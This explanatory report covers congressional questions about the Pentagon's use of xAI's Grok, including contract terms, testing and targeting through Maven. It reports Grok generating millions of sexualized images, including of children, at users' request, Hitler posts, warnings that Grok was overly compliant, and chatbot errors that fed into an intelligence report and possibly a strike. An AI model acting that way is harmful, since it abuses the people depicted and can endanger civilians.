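Her other example was a scandal over sexualized images, which began when X users asked Grok to undress people in real photos. Researchers estimated that Grok produced more than three million sexual images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

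Eight US senators wrote to X and other AI companies on January 13, and a bipartisan group of 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI on January 23, the National Law Review reported. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3 as part of an investigation into illegal content, according to *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026). In April, Ossoff asked in *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026) how many people X and xAI employed to identify such uses.

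The image scandal is much better documented than the NSA review, but it is less relevant to Grok's fitness for military work, because a military version might not generate images at all. The scandal should concern the Pentagon mainly because xAI had let another serious failure reach the public about six months after the Hitler posts.

Warren sent Hegseth ten questions. She asked for the classified agreement, the Pentagon's communications with Musk and xAI about it, a summary of the NSA and GSA concerns, and what the Pentagon had done about each. She also asked whether the Pentagon would put Grok into "critical operational systems" and, if so, how it would keep Grok from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions".

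Her last question was whether the Pentagon had tested and evaluated Grok, and what the tests were. This may have been the most useful of the ten. The Pentagon could have known about Grok's weaknesses and still had good reasons to use it, for instance if it kept Grok away from tasks where they were dangerous. A description of the tests would help show whether it had done that.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

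When Warren wrote in March, the Pentagon was trying to replace Anthropic's Claude, which had been the only AI model available in its most sensitive systems. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept an "any lawful use" standard, which would let the military use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the company. Anthropic insisted on barring mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported that xAI accepted the standard.

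The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose but would accept only the limits in US law, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. It then formally labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and began phasing Claude out of its classified networks over six months, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the move off Claude was nearly complete by September.

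This dispute offers an explanation other than favoritism toward Musk for the Pentagon's decision on Grok. The Pentagon was about to lose its only classified model, and xAI was willing to sign while Google and OpenAI were still negotiating. But an urgent need for a replacement would also have tempted officials to overlook warnings about Grok, which makes Warren's question about testing more important.

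On March 25, Warner and five other senators (2026) raised the dispute with the companies. They sent Musk the same argument, word for word, that they sent the heads of OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, and did not mention Grok's Hitler posts or Musk's time in government. They criticized the Pentagon's January AI strategy for ignoring legal oversight and meaningful testing. Defense One (2026) had reported that the strategy counted "responsible AI" among the "blockers" the Pentagon should remove.

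The senators asked Musk which models the Pentagon had, at what classification levels, and whether xAI had trained or tested any of them for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance. They also asked whether the contract required a "human on the loop", a person who supervises an autonomous attack and can step in, and under what circumstances the company would go along with unlawful uses. Few executives would answer that last question candidly, but the questions about contract terms were specific enough to be worth asking. A company can answer those without waiting for Hegseth, if its contract allows.

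The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a software supplier, should decide how the military operates, but the law leaves many uses of the technology unrestricted. In her July 6 letter, Warren pointed out that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons and that it regularly buys commercial data containing Americans' personal information. A Pentagon directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Department can rewrite it, and Warren asked whether it planned to. A contractual ban of the kind Anthropic wanted would therefore have added real limits.

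### The eight-company agreements

By July, Warren's inquiry had widened beyond xAI. On May 1, the Pentagon had announced classified AI agreements with SpaceX, which now included xAI, and with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Warren asked for the full terms of all eight and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. Her only question specifically about xAI was how its February agreement differed from the May agreements. The answer could show whether xAI, which signed early, had accepted weaker safeguards than the companies that held out longer.

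Warren still suspected favoritism, but now toward a different company, Reflection. She asked why the Pentagon had chosen the company, which had yet to release an AI model, and whether any official had communicated with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about the award. She did not present evidence that anyone had.

Most of Warren's other questions were about how the Pentagon used AI. She asked whether it did so to analyze bulk data on Americans or to help select targets, how it checked the accuracy of targeting information, and how it compared models from different companies. The Pentagon had announced that more than 1.3 million of its employees had used its AI tools in five months. As Warren noted, that figure measures how much people use the tools, not whether the answers are any good.

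Three weeks before Warren asked about targets, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley said in a sworn statement that Grok "enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran, as Fields reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (2026). The administration was using the statement to defend an xAI data center against a pollution lawsuit, so Stanley had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The passage also doesn't make clear whether Grok helped choose the targets or sped up other parts of the planning, the distinction Warren was asking about.

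In October, Raskin and Garcia asked Trump about reports that he had sought Grok's advice on how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. They told him the law required him to preserve any such exchanges, and they requested a closed-door briefing, according to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026).

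## What has the Pentagon answered, and what has come out by other routes?

No Pentagon reply to Warren, Friedman or Ossoff has become public, nor has any GSA reply to Garcia and Lynch. Officials may have answered some of them privately. Most of what the public knows about the military's use of Grok comes from two lawsuits, one over contract documents and the other over air pollution.

### The Pentagon's own statements

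In September 2025, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon about the concerns in Warren's letter and whether Hegseth planned to respond. A spokesperson replied, "For Congressional correspondence, the department responds directly to the author," which leaves it unclear whether Hegseth ever answered Warren.

If he did, Warren was not satisfied. In a July 2026 letter, she wrote that despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given no details of its classified AI contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She also complained of its "continued refusal" to provide answers. But the earlier request she cited was a March 23 letter about Anthropic, not either of her letters about xAI. Her complaint is good evidence that she still had no contract terms by July, but weaker evidence that nobody had answered her simpler questions, such as whether officials had discussed the award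 with Musk. If they had not, though, the Pentagon would have had good reason to say so publicly.

Reporters also got few direct answers from the Pentagon. In July 2025, it gave NBC News a statement about "questionable outputs" and managing the risks, but the CDAO did not answer a question about why it had chosen xAI. The military news site Task & Purpose asked whether the new contracts would cover live weapons or classified information. A defense official replied that the awards would let the Department use "the technology and talent" of American AI companies, but did not address weapons or classified information. Seven months later, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems.

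The promise to manage the risks was a fair answer for a prototype, since prototypes are meant to reveal faults before anyone relies on the product. It became less adequate as Grok moved toward real operations. In January 2026, days after the outcry over Grok's sexualized images, Hegseth promised to put leading AI models "on every unclassified and classified network" in the Department, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

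When Grok joined GenAI.mil in August, an official who asked not to be named told Vincent that the Pentagon was "moving at wartime speed" and that a range of AI models would help troops "act with confidence".

### The contract papers

The Intercept obtained its 400 pages of contract papers by suing, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The papers cover the July 2025 agreements with all four companies, along with some later amendments.

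The contracts partly answer Warren's question about what work xAI would do. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas of work. "Autonomous systems" could mean drones or software that sorts supply requests, so the phrase doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to let Grok control weapons.

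The companies also agreed to train military staff, join them in simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that the forecasting was a conflict of interest. It makes sense to ask for these forecasts because a company knows its own models best, but the Pentagon also needs someone independent to check them, especially those from xAI, which had released Grok 4 without a safety report.

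The public can read what the project was for in July 2025. Later versions of the contracts added to what the Pentagon was buying, but the government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which allowed its models on classified networks, has a section called "System Oversight", though the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on xAI or Google, but it was still waiting for those two companies' classified agreements. The xAI papers it received cover earlier prototype work, and xAI's classified deal may contain the same section.

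It is also unclear whether the released papers are the final versions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom turn down a request. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. OpenAI said it had rejected the language. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

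If the Pentagon released one draft by mistake, some of the xAI papers could be drafts too. The episode also suggests that at least some officials wanted models that rarely refuse. The Intercept did not report such a clause in xAI's papers, but it would be worrying there because GSA officials had reportedly warned that Grok was already too compliant.

### Stanley's sworn statement

The most specific official account of Grok's military use is still the one Stanley gave in the xAI pollution case. In April 2026, the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI, arguing that it was running gas turbines to power the data centers behind Grok without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. It asked for penalties of $124,426 per day of violation and an order to stop the turbines until xAI had the permits.

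On June 15, the Justice Department filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), which asked the court to dismiss the case. The department attached the statement by Stanley, who heads the CDAO. He called Grok's continued availability "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only four proprietary AI models that could support national security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on both Secret and Top Secret networks.

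He also said that the government version of Grok runs in systems including Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, and supports missions including "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", according to The Debrief (2026). Warren had asked in March whether the Pentagon would put Grok into "critical operational systems". Stanley's statement shows that it has, although he gave it to a court and not to her.

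It is much less clear how much Grok contributed to the strikes on Iran. The Justice Department credited Grok in its brief with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. In Stanley's own sentence, which The Debrief printed in full, "MSS frontier workflows" enabled the strikes. MSS is Maven Smart System, and "frontier workflows" presumably means tasks that use the most advanced AI models. Stanley gave this as an example of how the Pentagon uses Grok, but his wording doesn't rule out a role for other companies' models.

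In March, the government had to acknowledge that the military was also still using Anthropic's Claude in the war, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). The war began at the end of February, within days of xAI's agreement on classified use. The published quotations from Stanley's statement do not date the 96 hours, but if those hours fell early in the war, Grok had very little time to become important.

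Maven also does a lot that doesn't need a chatbot. Palantir, which makes Maven, lists six capabilities, including generative AI, target management and detecting objects in images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Grok may have summarized intelligence reports while other software found the targets.

Some news coverage claimed much more than Stanley did. The Debrief wrote that Grok had "fired" the missiles. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* pointed out that the filing does not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself.

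Stanley was under oath, so it is hard to believe he invented Grok's presence in Maven. But a court was unlikely to test his account. The Justice Department argued that the government had a right to drop the case for any reason, and that judges should not review its reasons.

Stanley's statement also makes Warren's concern about dependence on one supplier look stronger than it did in 2025. He said that "many tools" would suffer severely if the Pentagon could not deploy and upgrade Grok. Two months later, the unnamed official told Vincent that the Pentagon was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Both claims can be true only if the Pentagon could replace Grok fairly quickly, which would mean Stanley overstated the danger of the lawsuit.

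The case also shows how being a military supplier can help Musk beyond the value of the contract. Grok's military role gave the government an argument for ending the NAACP's lawsuit, which sought more for 17 days of violations than the roughly $2 million xAI had received at the start of its Pentagon agreement. The administration might have stepped in anyway, since it also cited its general policies on energy and AI, and Mississippi opposed the suit too.

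### Testing

The Pentagon has told the public more about Grok's security clearances than about how well it works. Vincent reported that Grok is cleared for Impact Level 5 on GenAI.mil. That clearance covers whether a computing environment can safely hold sensitive data, so a cleared chatbot can still make up facts.

Stanley mentioned the "enormous resources required for initial certification" of AI providers on Secret and Top Secret networks. Someone evidently reviewed xAI's systems before they went onto those networks, but that review may also have been mostly about security. The Pentagon has published no results on Grok's accuracy, its resistance to manipulation or its performance against rival models. Warren cited warnings about all three in March.

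Khlaaf doubted from the start that there had been time for proper checks. She told DefenseScoop in 2025 that test and evaluation usually takes much longer than the CDAO took over the four awards, and that cuts had halved the size of the Pentagon's testing office. She thought the four companies' commercial models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military work.

She acknowledged that some experimental projects don't need such checks, but argued that this one did because the CDAO had announced it as an answer to "critical national security challenges". Her argument was debatable in July 2025, when nobody had yet used Grok in an operation and the CDAO could still have tested it during the project, but it is much harder to dismiss now that Grok supports targeting.

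Glenn Parham, the former CDAO technical lead, expected xAI to need more time than the other three companies to make its technology fully available to the military, according to NBC News. But xAI agreed to classified use before Google and OpenAI did. It may have worked faster than he expected, but it also accepted the Pentagon's terms sooner, which doesn't show whether its model was ready.

Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May, in his *Written Statement for the Record*, that the Pentagon offers AI companies "the ability to test and refine systems in live environments". Live testing is a sensible way to improve logistics software, but in targeting, an error could kill people before anyone noticed it.

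### Which questions have public answers?

The table compares the lawmakers' main questions with what has come out.

| Question | Status in public | What has come out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the CDAO choose xAI? | Unanswered | A procurement entry marked "competed", with no criteria and no list of rivals | HigherGov |
| Did officials discuss the award with Musk while he worked for the government? | Unanswered | Hegseth received Musk and xAI staff on May 21, 2025, but no agenda is public | Taylor and Ulmer |
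| What work does xAI do? | Partly answered | The general aims of the prototypes; the government redacted later additions | The Intercept |
| How does the Pentagon protect its data from xAI and SpaceX? | Partly answered | A security clearance for GenAI.mil, but nothing on who can read prompts and logs | Vincent |
| How did the Pentagon test Grok, and with what results? | Unanswered | Security clearances only | Vincent |
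| Does the military use Grok in targeting? | Partly answered | Grok supports targeting through Maven; its exact role is unclear | The Debrief |
| Who is accountable if Grok fails? | Unanswered | No named official or procedure | None |

The Intercept's lawsuit could not have settled the first two questions because it sought signed contracts. Any record of how the CDAO compared the companies, or of a conversation with Musk, would be in other files. Someone could request those files under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government can often withhold records of its internal deliberations, so an investigator with a subpoena has a better chance of getting them.

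The CDAO probably started planning the program while Musk was still in government, since he left at the end of May 2025 and OpenAI had its agreement by June 17. xAI's award came about 45 days after he left. In his May testimony, Stanley said that since July 2025 the CDAO had cut the time it takes to award other transaction agreements from years to "as little as 45 days". At that speed, the CDAO could in theory have handled the whole selection after Musk left, but Stanley was describing later awards.

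### Hearings, investigations and bills

No public record shows a hearing, subpoena, audit or inspector general's review devoted to xAI's award.

The hearing on May 14, 2026, for which Stanley wrote his testimony, may have been the best opportunity for public questions. Its chairman was Don Bacon, the Republican who had helped lead the July 2025 letter to Musk about Grok's Hitler posts. In his written statement, Stanley credited Maven and a data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran, but did not mention Grok or xAI. A month later, he told a federal court that Grok was vital to national security.

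A judge in a pollution case got a more specific account of Grok's military role than the subcommittee that oversees the CDAO got from Stanley's written testimony. The omission has a fairly innocent explanation, since Stanley named no AI company in the testimony and the hearing was about his whole office.

In August, Warren and three other Democrats asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine a related subject, government awards to companies with ties to President Trump's sons, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Garcia, Blumenthal, Duckworth Urge DoD Watchdog to Investigate $3.2 Billion* (2026). She does not appear to have made a similar request about xAI, which is odd because her questions about Musk are the kind the inspector general investigates.

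In September, Democratic lawmakers asked defense officials for an investigation into AI errors in military operations. They were concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

Raskin and Garcia described two such errors in their October letter to Trump, which House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) published. In one, the military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. The other was a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children. Raskin and Garcia suggested the strike might have been based on faulty advice from a chatbot.

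They did not say which chatbot misidentified the cargo, and no public evidence links Grok to either case. The ship incident is still a good reason to press the Pentagon about testing and accountability. A chatbot's mistake got into an intelligence report and nearly led to a confrontation with China, even though a person had written the report.

Congress could also set rules. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would require humans to make life-and-death military decisions, according to The Debrief. It would also ban the use of AI to govern nuclear weapons and restrict its use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Because the bill would apply to every supplier, it addresses the targeting questions better than a rule aimed at Musk would, but it would not reveal how xAI won its award.

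On the civilian side, Garcia and Lynch may be closer to an answer to their concern about security reviews. Wilkinson reported in October that the Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI's application for FedRAMP High, the program's strictest level of approval. But the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the government's personnel office were using Grok while that application was pending.
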